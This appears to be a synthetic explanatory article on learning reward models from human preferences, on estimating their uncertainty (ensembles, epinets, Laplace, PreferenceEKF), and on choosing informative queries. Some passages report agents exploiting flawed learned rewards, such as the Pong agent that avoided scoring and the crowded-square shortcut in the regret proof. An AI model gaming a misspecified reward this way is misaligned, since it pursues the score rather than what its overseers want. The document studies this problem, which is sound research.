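# Synthetic trajectories for finding and reducing uncertainty in learned objectives

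## Why a learned objective is uncertain, and how generated behaviour can test it

Reinforcement learning trains an AI system, the agent, by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a numerical score (the reward), and adjusts its behaviour to get more reward. The rules of a board game supply the reward, but driving through a city or answering a medical question has no built-in score, and a score written by hand tends to leave out things people care about. Developers therefore often ask people to judge examples of behaviour and train a second model, the reward model, to predict how highly people would rate a given behaviour. The agent learns from those predictions.

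A reward model outputs a number for any behaviour, but the number may mean very little when the behaviour is off-distribution, meaning unlike the model's training data. One remedy is to generate examples of the missing behaviour and have them judged before any agent acts that way. These examples are called synthetic trajectories. A trajectory is a sequence of states and actions, such as the positions and steering commands of a car over one trip. For a language model, it is a response or a whole transcript.

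### Learning an objective from judgements

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, showed contractors pairs of video clips, one to two seconds long, of a simulated robot or an Atari game. The contractor picked the better clip, called the two equal, or declined to compare them. The reward model assigned a number to every moment of a clip, and the clip's reward was the sum. To get from rewards to choices the researchers used the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952:

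P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Here r(A) is the reward of behaviour A. Only the difference matters. Equal rewards give a probability of 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73%, and a lead of 3 gives 95%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the observed choices as probable as possible, which amounts to minimising

loss = −(average over labelled pairs of log P(chosen preferred to rejected))

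If the model puts A ahead by 3 and the person chose A, the pair's loss is about 0.05. If the person chose B, the loss is about 3.05, so confident mistakes dominate the training. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes this as logistic regression on reward differences. The same formula and loss are standard for language models, where A and B are two responses to one prompt. A reward model that learns from comparisons this way is called a preference model.

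Comparisons are popular because people find them easier than scores. A rater may be sure which of two responses is more accurate without knowing whether either deserves 7.3 or 8.1. A fairly small number of comparisons can also be enough for training. Christiano and colleagues nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning on a set of simulated robotics tasks with 700 human comparisons per task. They also taught a simulated robot to do backflips with 900 comparisons, which took under an hour of human time.

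Other labels each apply to a single behaviour. A cost model predicts whether, or how badly, a behaviour breaks a safety limit, and it can learn from trajectories that people have marked as safe or unsafe. *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (Reddy, Dragan and colleagues, 2019) uses one model to cover both good and unsafe behaviour. The user marks each step of a trajectory as good, unsafe or neutral, and each class has a fixed reward. The model predicts the probability of each class and outputs the average of the three rewards, weighted by those probabilities.

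### Why the data fit more than one objective

Some of the ambiguity comes from the formula itself. Adding 100 to every reward leaves the differences between rewards unchanged, so the probabilities and the loss stay the same. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) points out that in language models the constant can even vary from prompt to prompt. This doesn't affect how one model ranks responses to a single prompt, but it makes comparisons between the raw scores of two models unreliable.

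A more serious kind of ambiguity comes from what the data leave out. Take an invented delivery car. Its designers have two candidates for what people want:

- progress minus 3 for each close pass of a pedestrian
- progress alone

Suppose no trip in the training data goes near a pedestrian. A labeller compares a trip with 10 points of progress to a trip with 8. Both candidates score the first trip 2 points higher, so both predict an 88% chance that the labeller will prefer it, and both incur the same loss. The same holds for every other pair in the data, so more labels of this kind would not separate the candidates. If the first trip also included one close pass, the first candidate would score it 7 against 8 and predict a 27% chance that people prefer it, while the second would still predict 88%. A penalty of any size for the close pass, or even a bonus, would fit the data equally well. The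 version a neural network learns depends on its architecture, its starting weights and its other training.

Reddy and colleagues illustrate the point with the trolley problem, in which a driver can divert a train that is about to hit several people onto a track where it will hit one. Someone who wants to minimise deaths and someone who refuses to cause a death by intervening will make the same choice whenever either track is empty or the current track holds fewer people. If training contains only such cases, the labels fit both views.

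*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) analyses what unlimited comparisons would reveal about the reward if people answered exactly as the Bradley–Terry model predicts. Comparisons of whole trajectories that begin in the agent's possible starting states leave two things undetermined. First, reward can be moved between steps in ways that change every trajectory's total by the same amount, which is harmless. Second, transitions that the agent cannot reach from its starting states can have any reward. This is also harmless while the agent stays in the same environment, but it can be harmful when the environment changes, and no guarantee holds if the new one has very different reachable states. The car's reward is even less certain than the theorem implies, because close passes are reachable but absent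 from the finite set of trips.

A companion result applies to generated behaviour because it covers fragments of trajectories that may start anywhere, including in states the agent could not have reached. If people compare such fragments, their comparisons determine the reward of every physically possible transition. Some of this information about the objective cannot be obtained by watching the agent from its usual starting point, however long one watches. The result assumes infinite data and a very specific pattern of human error, neither of which holds in practice.

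To measure how much real reward models diverge, Eisenstein and colleagues trained 25 for each task and model size. They started from five language models that differed only in the random seed of their original training, and fine-tuned each five times. On familiar data, the 25 had nearly the same accuracy. For summaries of Reddit posts, the largest size averaged 71.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. Each reward model then chose the best of 16 candidate outputs. Two reward models with different original seeds chose differently more than half the time, both for summaries and for helpful dialogue. Disagreement grew further after a language model had been trained with reinforcement learning to score highly. These were small models, of at most 3 billion parameters, but the gap did not close as they got larger within that range.

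An agent that optimises one of the many objectives that fit the data can behave in unintended ways. In one test, Christiano and colleagues collected comparisons only at the beginning of training. On the video game Pong, this sometimes produced an agent that avoided losing points but never tried to score, so it played endless identical rallies. The reward model had learned only part of the goal from early play. Language models have a similar but less obvious problem. *From Approximation to Emergence* notes that if every rejected response in a dataset is obviously bad, the data may teach format and coarse refusals but nothing about subtle truthfulness.

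### Missing knowledge and noisy labels

The doubt about the car's penalty is epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of data and which the right labels would remove. Label noise, by contrast, is inconsistency in the judgements themselves. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes preference labels as judgements people make under instructions, time pressure and possible ambiguity, so two reasonable annotators may disagree. Asking more people gives a better estimate of how often they disagree but doesn't remove the disagreement.

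The two kinds of uncertainty are easy to confuse because both pull a forecast towards 50%. Suppose a labeller compares two trips with equal progress and no pedestrians. Both candidate objectives give each trip a 50% chance of being preferred, so the answer doesn't help show which objective is right. Now suppose the labeller compares the pair in which the faster trip includes a close pass. If the two candidates are equally plausible, their forecasts of 27% and 88% average about 57%, which is also close to 50%, but the answer would be very informative. A method that chooses pairs only because their forecasts are closest to 50% will waste much of its labelling on pairs of the first kind. Distinguishing the two kinds of pair requires an estimate of how much the plausible objectives disagree, such as the spread of predictions among several models trained on the same task (ensemble disagreement).

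Researchers have to choose where to put the noise in a preference model. *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of methods for estimating reward uncertainty, explains that the usual Bradley–Terry model treats the reward as a fixed number and only the final choice as random. Some researchers make the reward random instead. Christiano and colleagues added an assumed 10% chance that the person answers at random, because people make mistakes even when one clip is far better, and the Bradley–Terry formula alone would let the error rate fall towards zero in those cases.

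Noise in people's choices can be useful. If people always chose the better trajectory, their choices would reveal only a ranking. Under Bradley–Terry noise, the frequency of each choice also reveals how much better one trajectory is, which is why Skalse and colleagues find noisy comparisons less ambiguous than perfect ones. But if labellers consistently reward a confident tone even when the answer is wrong, more labels from the same people will make the model more confident in the wrong objective.

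### Where the questions come from

A behaviour, or a pair of behaviours, that a labeller judges is a query, and developers have three main places to get one.

The simplest source of test behaviour is whatever the agent happens to do. Christiano and colleagues drew ten times as many pairs from the agent's recent play as they needed and showed people the pairs on which their reward models disagreed most. But the agent may never do what needs testing. Reddy and colleagues built a navigation task in which the agent trained in the corner opposite a trap. Reward models that learned only from its real movements never learned to recognise the trap.

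Another source is a fixed pool of existing examples, such as recorded trips or logged conversations, from which an algorithm picks the most useful. Settles (2009) found in *Active Learning Literature Survey* that this arrangement was more common in applied work. Pool examples are realistic because they record real events, but the algorithm can't pick a close pass if the car's logs don't contain any.

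The remaining option is query synthesis, in which the learner constructs the query from scratch. Settles traces it to learning theory and to Angluin (1988), in *Queries and Concept Learning*. In that framework, a learner tries to identify an unknown set. It can construct any element and ask whether that element belongs to the set. This is called a membership query, and the answer is one bit. In one example, the unknown set contains all pairs of poker hands in which the first beats the second. The learner could ask whether two twos beat two jacks, and the answer would be no.

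Angluin also showed that a learner free to ask about any example may still need too many queries. If the unknown set is a single string of n binary digits, the learner needs 2ⁿ − 1 membership queries in the worst case, more than a million for 20 digits, because each "no" rules out only one string. Queries work far better when the learner can start from a known mistake. For one family of logical rules, the algorithm takes a case that its current rule gets wrong, deletes one feature at a time and asks again to find out which features matter. In the car example, it would take a trip that people disliked and remove the rain, then the speed, then the pedestrian.

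Finding the mistake is the hard part. Angluin assumed an oracle that could return a counterexample to a wrong rule, acknowledged that a human expert might not do this reliably, and offered random testing as a substitute. A rule that is wrong on at least 1% of cases has less than a 5% chance of passing 300 random tests. But that 1% is measured on the distribution the tests are drawn from, and "progress alone" would pass 300 tests drawn from ordinary trips.

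Angluin already saw that a system may struggle to synthesise cases, such as simulated X-rays, that are realistic enough for an expert to judge.

### The loop, and who supplies what

Put together, these pieces make a cycle. For the car it would run as follows.

1. Generate: a model of the street and the car produces candidate trips, some of them with pedestrians close to the road.
2. Score: an acquisition function, a formula for how useful a label would be, rates each candidate.
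3. Label: a person, or some substitute for one, judges the highest-rated candidates.
4. Retrain: the reward model learns from the old and new labels together.
5. Check: somebody tests whether the objective is now good enough to use, and if it is not, the cycle begins again.

The survey *From Selection to Generation* (Xia, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2025) covers language models in active learning, the study of how to choose what to label, and describes much the same cycle. In its version, the cycle ends when the labelling budget runs out or the model meets some criterion, such as no longer changing. Neither event shows that the objective is right. Reddy and colleagues let the user watch the generated trajectories and stop when the model seems to have learned which behaviour is good and which is bad. This is a better test, although it covers only the behaviour displayed during the cycle.

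Xia and colleagues also distinguish the source of an example from the source of its label. Either can be real or synthetic. For a language model, a response counts as real here if the model produced it in ordinary use or training, and as synthetic if someone had it generated to obtain a judgement.

| | Real label (a person, or a measurement) | Synthetic label (a model's judgement) |
|---|---|---|
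| Real behaviour | New knowledge, limited to what the agent already does | Cheap coverage of familiar behaviour, with the labelling model's errors |
| Synthetic behaviour | New knowledge about situations that have not occurred, if the labeller can make sense of them | Unlimited quantity; new knowledge only if the labelling model knows something the learner does not |

The experiments with human contractors by Christiano and colleagues belong in the top left. The method of Reddy and colleagues belongs in the bottom left, although their users were programs that read the true reward directly. Those labels were still informative because they came from outside the learner, but a strange trajectory could not confuse the programs as it might confuse a person. Labels can also come from a physical experiment. Settles describes a laboratory robot that designed its own yeast experiments and took its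 labels from whether the yeast grew.

Model labels are far cheaper than human ones. Xia and colleagues report large savings from using them, but also biases that the labelling models inherit from their own training data. The choice of labeller matters most in the bottom right case. Suppose the car's reward model has converged on "progress alone", and its developers use it to label imagined trips past pedestrians. It will rate the close passes highly, and retraining on those labels will make it more certain without adding any information about what people want.

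## Measuring how uncertain a learned objective is

Developers estimate epistemic uncertainty by comparing several versions of the objective that all fit the labels. The methods differ mainly in how they obtain these versions and how much computation they need.

### A posterior over reward weights

The Bayesian method starts with an explicit list of candidate rewards. Suppose the reward is a weighted sum of a few features, such as progress and close passes for the delivery car. Developers assign a starting probability to every combination of weights. After each answer, they multiply each combination's probability by how likely that answer would be if those weights were correct, then rescale the probabilities to sum to 1. The result is the posterior distribution.

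Suppose the two candidates from the previous section, "progress minus 3 per close pass" and "progress alone", each start with a probability of 50%. The first predicts a 27% chance that the labeller will prefer the faster trip with the close pass, and the second predicts 88%. The chance that the labeller rejects that trip is therefore 73% under the first candidate and 12% under the second. If the labeller does reject it, the first candidate's probability rises to 0.73 / (0.73 + 0.12), or 86%. A second identical answer raises it to 97%.

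The computation this requires grows quickly with the number of weights. Ten possible values for each of ten weights make ten billion combinations. Researchers can avoid listing them all with Markov chain Monte Carlo, a random walk that visits combinations in proportion to their posterior probability. But neural networks have far more weights. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (Zhou and Biyik, 2026) notes that Bayesian methods for choosing questions have mostly stayed with small models for this reason. Even a Gaussian (bell-shaped) approximation needs a covariance for every pair of weights, which makes a table of 25 million entries for a network with only 5,000 weights.

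The posterior also covers only the objectives that the developers allowed for. If people dislike trips that splash cyclists but no feature records splashing, more answers will concentrate the posterior on whichever wrong objective best fits the answers.

### Ensembles and confidence bounds

An ensemble replaces the posterior with K reward models, trained on the same task from different random starting weights and sometimes on different samples of the labels. For a behaviour x, the average of their scores is the estimate and the standard deviation is the uncertainty:

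mean(x) = (r₁(x) + … + r_K(x)) / K

spread(x) = √( Σₖ (rₖ(x) − mean(x))² / (K − 1) )

The confidence bounds lie a chosen multiple, β, of the spread on either side:

lower(x) = mean(x) − β · spread(x)

upper(x) = mean(x) + β · spread(x)

If five models score a trip 6, 7, 8, 9 and 10, the mean is 8 and the spread is about 1.6. With β = 2, the bounds are 4.8 and 11.2. Suppose a second trip is more familiar and has bounds of 7.6 and 8.4. The first trip could then be up to 3.6 points worse or better than the second, so the chance that people prefer it could range from 3% to 97%.

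These formulas do not guarantee that the true reward lies between the bounds. *UBP2* (2026), which presents a planning method for learning from preferences, assumes in its proof that the models' errors stay within the bounds with high probability. In practice it uses an ensemble, which it describes as an approximation.

The constant that comparisons leave undetermined can also inflate the spread between models, even when they agree on every comparison. To limit this, *RewardUQ* adds a training penalty that keeps each model's rewards centred near zero. One can also measure the spread of the difference between two rewards from the same model, since the constant cancels. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan, 2025) did this for ten reward models and still found substantial disagreement, so constant offsets did not explain it.

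Whole networks take a lot of compute to train and a lot of space to store. Banerjee and colleagues calculated that ten separate copies of their model, with about two billion parameters each, would take up roughly 90 GB. They instead trained one copy part of the way, froze it, and attached ten small output layers, or heads. This took 9.34 GB and left only 20,480 parameters to train. However, the heads can differ only in how they use the features from the frozen network. If those features don't encode how close a pedestrian is, the heads can't capture uncertainty about that distance.

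Low-rank adapters (LoRA) are a compromise in which each ensemble member gets its own small set of adjustments throughout the network, so its features can differ too. With any of these designs, the spread among members does not reveal an error they all share.

### Uncertainty from a single network

Osband, Asghari and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models via Epistemic Neural Networks*, use a single large network with a small extra one, called an epinet, attached to it:

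output(x, z) = base(x) + epinet(features(x), z)

Here z is a list of random numbers. Each draw of z gives a slightly different model, and the variation across draws measures uncertainty. Part of the epinet is a fixed random network that makes the outputs vary with z from the start. Training adjusts the rest of the epinet to cancel this variation where there are labels, and some variation should remain where there are no labels. An epistemic neural network is any network with a random input used in this way, including an ensemble if z determines which member is used.

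The large network runs only once per example, and each further draw of z needs only a pass through the epinet. Earlier work that Osband and colleagues cite found that an epinet could outperform ensembles of hundreds of members with less computation than two members require. But developers must tune the amount of initial variation, and the only information the epinet receives about each example is the features that the base network produces.

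The Laplace approximation needs no random input. Developers train one model and then measure how sharply the training loss rises as they move the weights away from their best values. A steep rise means that the data leave little room for doubt about that weight. The result is a Gaussian posterior centred on the trained model. For all the weights of a large language model the calculation is usually intractable, so most researchers apply it only to the last layer. If φ(x) is the list of features entering that layer, the uncertainty is

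spread(x) = √( φ(x)ᵀ H⁻¹ φ(x) )

In the simplified version that *RewardUQ* tested, H is a table of squared feature differences and their cross-products, summed over all labelled pairs, with a small constant λ added to the diagonal. Suppose the car's developers have labelled 100 pairs that each differ by 2 points of progress and contain no close passes. With λ = 0.1, the uncertainty is 0.05 for the progress weight and 3.2 for the close-pass weight. Labelling one more pair, which differs by 2 points of progress and one close pass, reduces the close-pass uncertainty to just under 1.

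The estimated uncertainty falls by the same amount whichever trip the labeller prefers, because this version of H depends only on which pairs have labels. A careless answer therefore reduces it as much as a careful one. The Laplace approximation also describes only the area around one solution, so it can miss a very different objective that fits the data equally well.

Dropout is the easiest method to add, and it requires training only one model. The network randomly switches off some of its units on each pass, and developers measure uncertainty as the spread of its outputs over many passes. However, this spread depends on the share of units switched off, which the developers choose, and it does not necessarily shrink as labels accumulate. Osband and colleagues cite several studies that found dropout to be a poor approximation of a Bayesian posterior.

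### PreferenceEKF: a posterior in a few directions

Zhou and Biyik's own method, PreferenceEKF, makes a Bayesian posterior computationally practical for a neural network by letting the weights vary in only a limited number of directions. In their main experiments, it works as follows.

1. Train the network on 8 labelled comparisons and save 200 snapshots of its weights along the way.
2. Extract from the snapshots the 200 directions in which the weights varied most. Every candidate network is now the final snapshot plus some combination of these directions.
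3. Place a broad Gaussian distribution over the 200 coordinates. Its covariance table has 40,000 entries.
4. After each new answer, update the distribution with an extended Kalman filter, a method that engineers use to track moving objects from noisy measurements. The filter shifts the mean in proportion to the gap between the answer and the predicted probability, and narrows the distribution in the directions that the answer informs.
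5. Draw 100 networks from the distribution and use their disagreements to choose the next question.

The filter treats the Bradley–Terry curve as a straight line near the current estimate, which makes each update a short calculation. Each update also uses only the latest answer, whereas the rival methods in the study retrained on all the answers so far.

Zhou and Biyik tested PreferenceEKF on 12 simulated control tasks with 60 questions each, using noisy answers generated from the true reward. Its runs took about 12 minutes. An ensemble of five took roughly five times as long, Laplace took 355 minutes, and Markov chain Monte Carlo on the last layer took 780. PreferenceEKF predicted unseen preferences better than the ensemble, dropout and Laplace, and about as well as Markov chain Monte Carlo.

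Overall, the version of the method that chose its questions did not do significantly better than the version that asked random ones, although choosing questions did help the ensemble, Laplace and Monte Carlo methods. With labels from crowdworkers, no method predicted the labels well, and none gained from choosing its questions. Zhou and Biyik suspect that the crowdworkers differed from one another in their preferences, which a Gaussian with a single peak cannot represent. The method is also sensitive to its noise settings and has not been tested on reward models the size of large language models.

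### Accuracy, calibration and the *RewardUQ* comparison

A model is calibrated if its probabilities match how often the predicted events happen. When it assigns a 90% chance that people will prefer the first response, they should do so in about 90% of such cases. The usual measure, expected calibration error, groups predictions with similar probabilities and averages the gap between predicted and actual frequencies. If a model assigns 90% to half its predictions and is right on 80% of them, and assigns 60% to the other half and is right on 60% of them, its error is 0.05.

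Good calibration is not enough by itself. A model that always says 50% is perfectly calibrated once each pair counts in both orders, but it is useless. *RewardUQ* therefore also measures accuracy, and splits the correct and incorrect predictions into confident and unconfident ones. A prediction is confident if the two responses' reward intervals don't overlap. The main score rewards confident correct predictions and penalises confident mistakes:

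score = CT / (T + 0.2F) − CF / (F + 0.2T)

T and F are the numbers of correct and incorrect predictions, and CT and CF are the numbers of confident predictions in each group. If a model gets 80 of 100 comparisons right, 40 of them confidently, and is confident in 2 of its 20 errors, it scores 0.48 − 0.06 = 0.42. A separate calibration error measures how far the actual frequencies fall outside the predicted bounds. Bounds of 0% and 100% would always have zero calibration error, so the confidence score is also needed.

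The study compared four methods: 20 small heads, 8 low-rank adapters, dropout with 20 random masks, and a Laplace approximation on a linear head. It trained them on three preference datasets of about 62,000 to 273,000 pairs and tested them on RewardBench, a standard benchmark. The underlying language models had 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, but the study used adapters and dropout only with models of up to 4 billion.

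The linear head scored highest in most settings but fell behind the small heads on one of the training datasets. Model size and the choice of starting model affected the scores most. Methods that kept the base network frozen did much better when that network had already been trained as a reward model, on about 26 million preference pairs, than when it was a general language model. The benefit of size levelled off, which the study attributes to overconfidence in larger models.

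In the two model sizes studied most closely, 0.6 and 4 billion parameters, expected calibration error stayed below 0.1 and the error of the bounds stayed below 0.01. At 32 billion parameters, the error of the bounds rose sharply for the small heads on a general model. PreferenceEKF had the lowest expected calibration error of the five methods in its own study, but Zhou and Biyik measured this on a single task with three runs.

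### Does estimated uncertainty track error?

An uncertainty estimate is useful if the model makes larger errors where the estimate is high. Gleave and Irving (2022) tested this in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, with discouraging results. They fine-tuned ensembles of reward models on human comparisons of summaries, starting each member from the same pretrained language model with a new random final layer. Over a budget of 4,096 labels, choosing to label the pairs on which the members disagreed most worked no better than choosing pairs at random.

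To find out why, they trained a separate model on all the human labels and treated its predicted probabilities as the truth, which let them calculate the exact error of every ensemble prediction. The correlation between error and disagreement was 0.25 for ensembles of 3 and at most 0.36 for ensembles of 42. By their calculation, disagreement explained at most 13% of the variation in error.

The ensembles' probabilities were nonetheless well calibrated, even when the ensembles were trained on Reddit summaries and tested on news articles. Calibration tests total uncertainty, which includes label noise, so a model can be well calibrated even if it can't separate the uncertainty that more labels would remove from the rest. Gleave and Irving suspected that the ensemble members were too similar because they all started from the same pretrained model. That explanation fits Eisenstein and colleagues'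 finding that reward models with different pretraining seeds often choose different responses.

Later work by Osband and colleagues, including Irving, found partly different results. On a set of text classification tasks, BERT, a small language model, needed half as many labels to match ordinary training when it had an epinet. Ensembles and dropout also reduced the number of labels needed, but methods that used only total uncertainty could fail to match ordinary training at all.

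In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) estimated uncertainty with an ensemble of heads on a model with 9 billion parameters. With fewer than 20,000 labels, their system matched conventional training on 200,000. However, a larger reward model simulated the human labels. The system also updated the language model continually as labels arrived, so the uncertainty estimate accounts for only part of the gain.

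Gleave and Irving's claim that ensembles don't help to choose labels therefore doesn't hold for language models in general. These results don't overturn their finding that disagreement tracks error only weakly, because saving labels is a different test from predicting error. An uncertainty estimate can be good enough to pick useful questions and still be too unreliable to certify that a particular reward is correct.

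### Checking that uncertainty has really fallen

A shrinking spread is weak evidence of progress, since ensemble members can converge on the same mistake. A better check uses human labels that were not used in training and come from a different distribution. For the car, that means trips on other streets and with more pedestrians, because a random sample of ordinary trips would have the same gap as the training data. The model should remain both accurate and well calibrated on the new labels. In such a test, the accuracy of Gleave and Irving's largest model did not drop. It agreed with labellers on about 65% of Reddit summaries and 66% of news summaries.

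Even very low error on held-out labels doesn't guarantee that an agent trained on the objective will behave well. Fluri and co-authors (2024) proved this in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*. They compare a reward model's average error on its data with the agent's regret, the true reward it loses by not following the best possible policy.

The proof relies on behaviour that is bad but rare in the data. Suppose ordinary trips are worth 0.8, and a shortcut through a crowded square is worth 0 and makes up 0.5% of the data. A reward model that scores ordinary trips correctly but gives the shortcut a 1 has an average error of 0.005. An agent that maximises this model's reward takes the shortcut every time and loses 0.8 per trip. If the shortcut is ten times rarer in the data, the average error is ten times smaller, but the regret is still 0.8.

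Fluri and co-authors also prove that a low enough error guarantees low regret if the data cover every state and action. But the required error depends on the rarest cases. In the example it is below 0.004, and in a realistic environment it may be far too small to achieve or verify. Penalties that keep the agent close to its original behaviour, which are common in training language models, don't remove the problem in general. These worst-case results show that a harmful reward model with low error can exist, not that training will usually produce one. *UBP2* has a related limitation, since explicitly including the error from preference learning in its regret bound would require further assumptions about the reward model and how fast it improves.

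Accurate uncertainty estimates can reduce this risk by making the agent cautious about rewards backed by little evidence. Banerjee and colleagues simulated a choice among three options in which the worst option had the noisiest reward estimate. A policy that ignored the noise did worse than random choice in 39% of runs, compared with 0.15% for a policy that accounted for it. The simulation supplied the exact noise level, which has to be estimated for a real reward model.

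The remaining check is to train an agent on the learned objective and judge its behavior. Zhou and Biyik trained agents on recorded trajectories scored by each of their reward models. They compared these agents with one trained on the true reward and one trained with every reward set to zero. The zero-reward comparison matters because an agent trained on good recordings can do well by imitating them, whatever rewards the model assigns. The reward models clearly differed in how well they predicted preferences, but the agents trained on them performed about equally well, at or slightly below the level of the agent trained on the true reward.

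## Choosing the most informative question

A simulator can produce far more trajectories than people can judge, so developers use an acquisition function to choose which ones to ask about. Some popular acquisition functions give their highest scores to questions whose answers provide no information.

### Scoring a question

The two candidate objectives for the delivery car each have a probability of 50%. The cautious objective subtracts 3 points from progress for each close pass, and the progress-only objective ignores close passes. Trip A makes 2 points of progress with one close pass, and Trip B makes 1 point with none.

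The cautious objective gives trip A a reward of −1 and trip B a reward of 1. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the chance that a labeller prefers A is 1/(1 + e²), or 0.12. The progress-only objective gives the trips rewards of 2 and 1, so the chance is 1/(1 + e⁻¹), or 0.73. The two probabilities average 0.425.

Uncertainty sampling selects the query whose answer is hardest to predict. The usual measure of unpredictability is entropy:

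H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

Entropy is 0 when the answer is certain and 1 bit when both answers are equally likely. For A against B, it is H(0.425) = 0.98 bits. If the labeller instead compares two identical trips, both objectives predict 0.5 and the entropy is 1 bit. Uncertainty sampling would therefore choose the identical trips, although the answer could not help.

*Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues, 2017) uses a different score, volume removal. After an answer, but before rescaling, the updated probabilities of the objectives add up to less than 1, and the shortfall is the volume removed. In the car example, they add up to 0.425 if the labeller prefers A, so 0.575 is removed. If the labeller prefers B, 0.425 is removed. The probabilities of these answers are 0.425 and 0.575, so the expected removal is 0.425 × 0.575 + 0.575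 × 0.425, or about 0.49.

In simulated driving, Sadigh and colleagues' method synthesised pairs of trajectories and approached the desired reward faster than methods that did not select or did not synthesise their questions. However, volume removal has the same flaw as uncertainty sampling. Two identical trips remove 0.5 of the volume whichever one the labeller picks, so they score higher than A against B. Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019) proved in *Asking Easy Questions* that no query can score higher than a set of identical trajectories. They argue that volume removal has worked in practice because the search for the best query tends to get stuck on other, more useful queries.

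Their alternative is information gain, the expected fall in uncertainty about the objective. For a comparison of two trips it equals

information gain = H(average forecast) − average of H(each objective's forecast)

For trips A and B, the calculation has three steps.

1. The entropy of the average forecast is H(0.425) = 0.98 bits.
2. The entropies of the separate forecasts are H(0.12) = 0.53 and H(0.73) = 0.84, which average 0.68 bits.
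3. The difference is 0.30 bits.

Calculating the gain from the uncertainty about the objectives gives the same figure. With two equally likely candidates, that uncertainty starts at 1 bit. The probability of the cautious objective falls to 14% if the labeller prefers A and rises to 77% if the labeller prefers B. On average, 0.70 bits of uncertainty remain, so the gain is 0.30 bits. For identical trips, the average forecast and each separate forecast all have an entropy of 1 bit, so the gain is 0.

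A third trip, C, makes 4 points of progress with two close passes. Comparing it with B shows how much the choice of score matters.

| Comparison | Chance that the labeller prefers the trip named first (cautious, progress-only) | Entropy of the answer | Expected volume removed | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two identical trips | 50%, 50% | 1.00 bit | 0.50 | 0 bits |
| A against B | 12%, 73% | 0.98 bits | 0.49 | 0.30 bits |
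| C against B | 5%, 95% | 1.00 bit | 0.50 | 0.72 bits |

Uncertainty sampling and volume removal cannot tell the best question in the table from the worthless one.

### Why informative questions tend to be easy

C against B is also an easy question. Someone who cares about close passes will almost certainly choose B, and someone who cares only about progress will almost certainly choose C. The information-gain formula favours easy questions because it subtracts the labeller's own uncertainty from the uncertainty about what the labeller will say. Bıyık and colleagues give the example of a household robot learning how fast to move, between 0 and 10 metres per second. Volume removal would compare 4.9 with 5.1, which splits the possibilities in half, but nobody can judge the difference by eye.

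They tested both scores on four simulated tasks, with 100 simulated users and 500,000 random candidate pairs. Learning the reward was faster with information gain in all four. They also recruited 15 people for simulations of driving and of a robot tossing objects, and 12 for a physical robot arm. Each person answered 15 questions from each method, in random order and without knowing which method had produced them. People found the information-gain questions easier in all three tasks. In the two simulations, they also preferred the behaviour learned from those questions.

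The same study gives a rule for when to stop asking questions. Developers assign each question a penalty, for burdens such as the labeller's time, and subtract it from the information gain to get a score. They stop when even the best remaining question has a negative score. If the penalty for a question about the car is 0.35 bits, C against B is worth asking and A against B is not. The rule is optimal because answers reveal overlapping information, so later questions cannot be expected to make up for the loss from asking a question with a negative score. But someone has to express people's time in bits, and a negative score shows only that the remaining questions look uninformative under the current belief. The rule can therefore end the questioning even when no candidate objective is right.

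Information gain also depends on the assumed model of human choice. Under Bradley–Terry, a comparison is easy whenever the rewards are far apart, even if the trajectories are too strange for a person to follow.

### The value of an answer

Information about an objective is useful only if it leads to better behaviour. The ideal acquisition function is therefore the value of information, the expected improvement in the agent's performance once it has learned from the answer:

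value of information = (expected best performance after the answer) − (best expected performance now)

Suppose the car will work on a street where it can drive only as in trip A or as in trip B. A has an expected reward of 0.5 × (−1) + 0.5 × 2 = 0.5, and B has a reward of 1, so the car should drive as in B. If the labeller prefers B, the car should still drive as in B. If the labeller prefers A, the expected reward of A rises to 1.58 and the car should switch, a gain of 0.58. The labeller has a 0.425 chance of preferring A, so asking the question raises the expected reward by 0.425 × 0.58, or about 0.25.

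Now suppose the car will work only on streets without pedestrians. The answer still provides 0.30 bits of information about the objective, but its value is zero because the car would drive the same way whatever the labeller said.

Developers can rarely compute the value of information for a realistic agent. For every possible answer to every candidate query, they would have to retrain the reward model, find the best behaviour under the new rewards and estimate how well it performs. With 10,000 candidate pairs and two possible answers for each, choosing a single question would take 20,000 rounds of retraining. Reddy and colleagues note that developers also often don't know the environment where the agent will eventually work, so they cannot measure its performance there. Their method instead uses four scores that are easier to compute, including ensemble disagreement and predicted reward.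 Even a complete calculation would have to judge performance by the current belief about the reward, because the true reward is still unknown.

### Uncertainty that changes no decision

Some methods choose questions by how the answers could affect decisions, without computing the full value of information. *Information Directed Reward Learning for Reinforcement Learning* (Lindner, Turchetta and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with a robot that collects food for a person whose tastes it doesn't know. The robot can take only four steps, and only two routes could be best. Both pass the cherry and neither reaches the pear, so learning how much the person likes cherries or pears would improve the reward model but could not change the choice of route. The robot needs to ask only about the apple and the corn, which are on different routes. A method that tries to learn every reward equally well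 would ask about all four foods.

Their algorithm, IDRL, repeats three steps.

1. Draw several reward functions from the current belief and find a good policy (a rule for choosing actions) for each.
2. Find the two policies whose difference in total reward is most uncertain.
3. Ask the question whose answer gives the most information about that difference.

In one test by Lindner and colleagues, a simulated robot had to move along a corridor and stop at a goal, and a program standing in for the human could rate 20 clips. For a swimming robot, regret (lost reward) was 2.4 with IDRL, 11.8 with random questions and 13.3 with information gain about the whole reward. For a four-legged robot, the figures were 2.2, 15 and 17.2. Information gain did slightly worse than random questions because it spread its questions over the whole corridor, including parts that did not yet matter for improving the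 policy. IDRL found better policies without necessarily learning a more accurate reward overall.

The advantage was less consistent on eight standard robot-control tasks with 1,400 comparisons each. IDRL learned faster on average but did worse than asking random questions on a few tasks. It also had to train extra policies, and in the corridor it ran for about 40 hours, compared with two or three for the alternatives.

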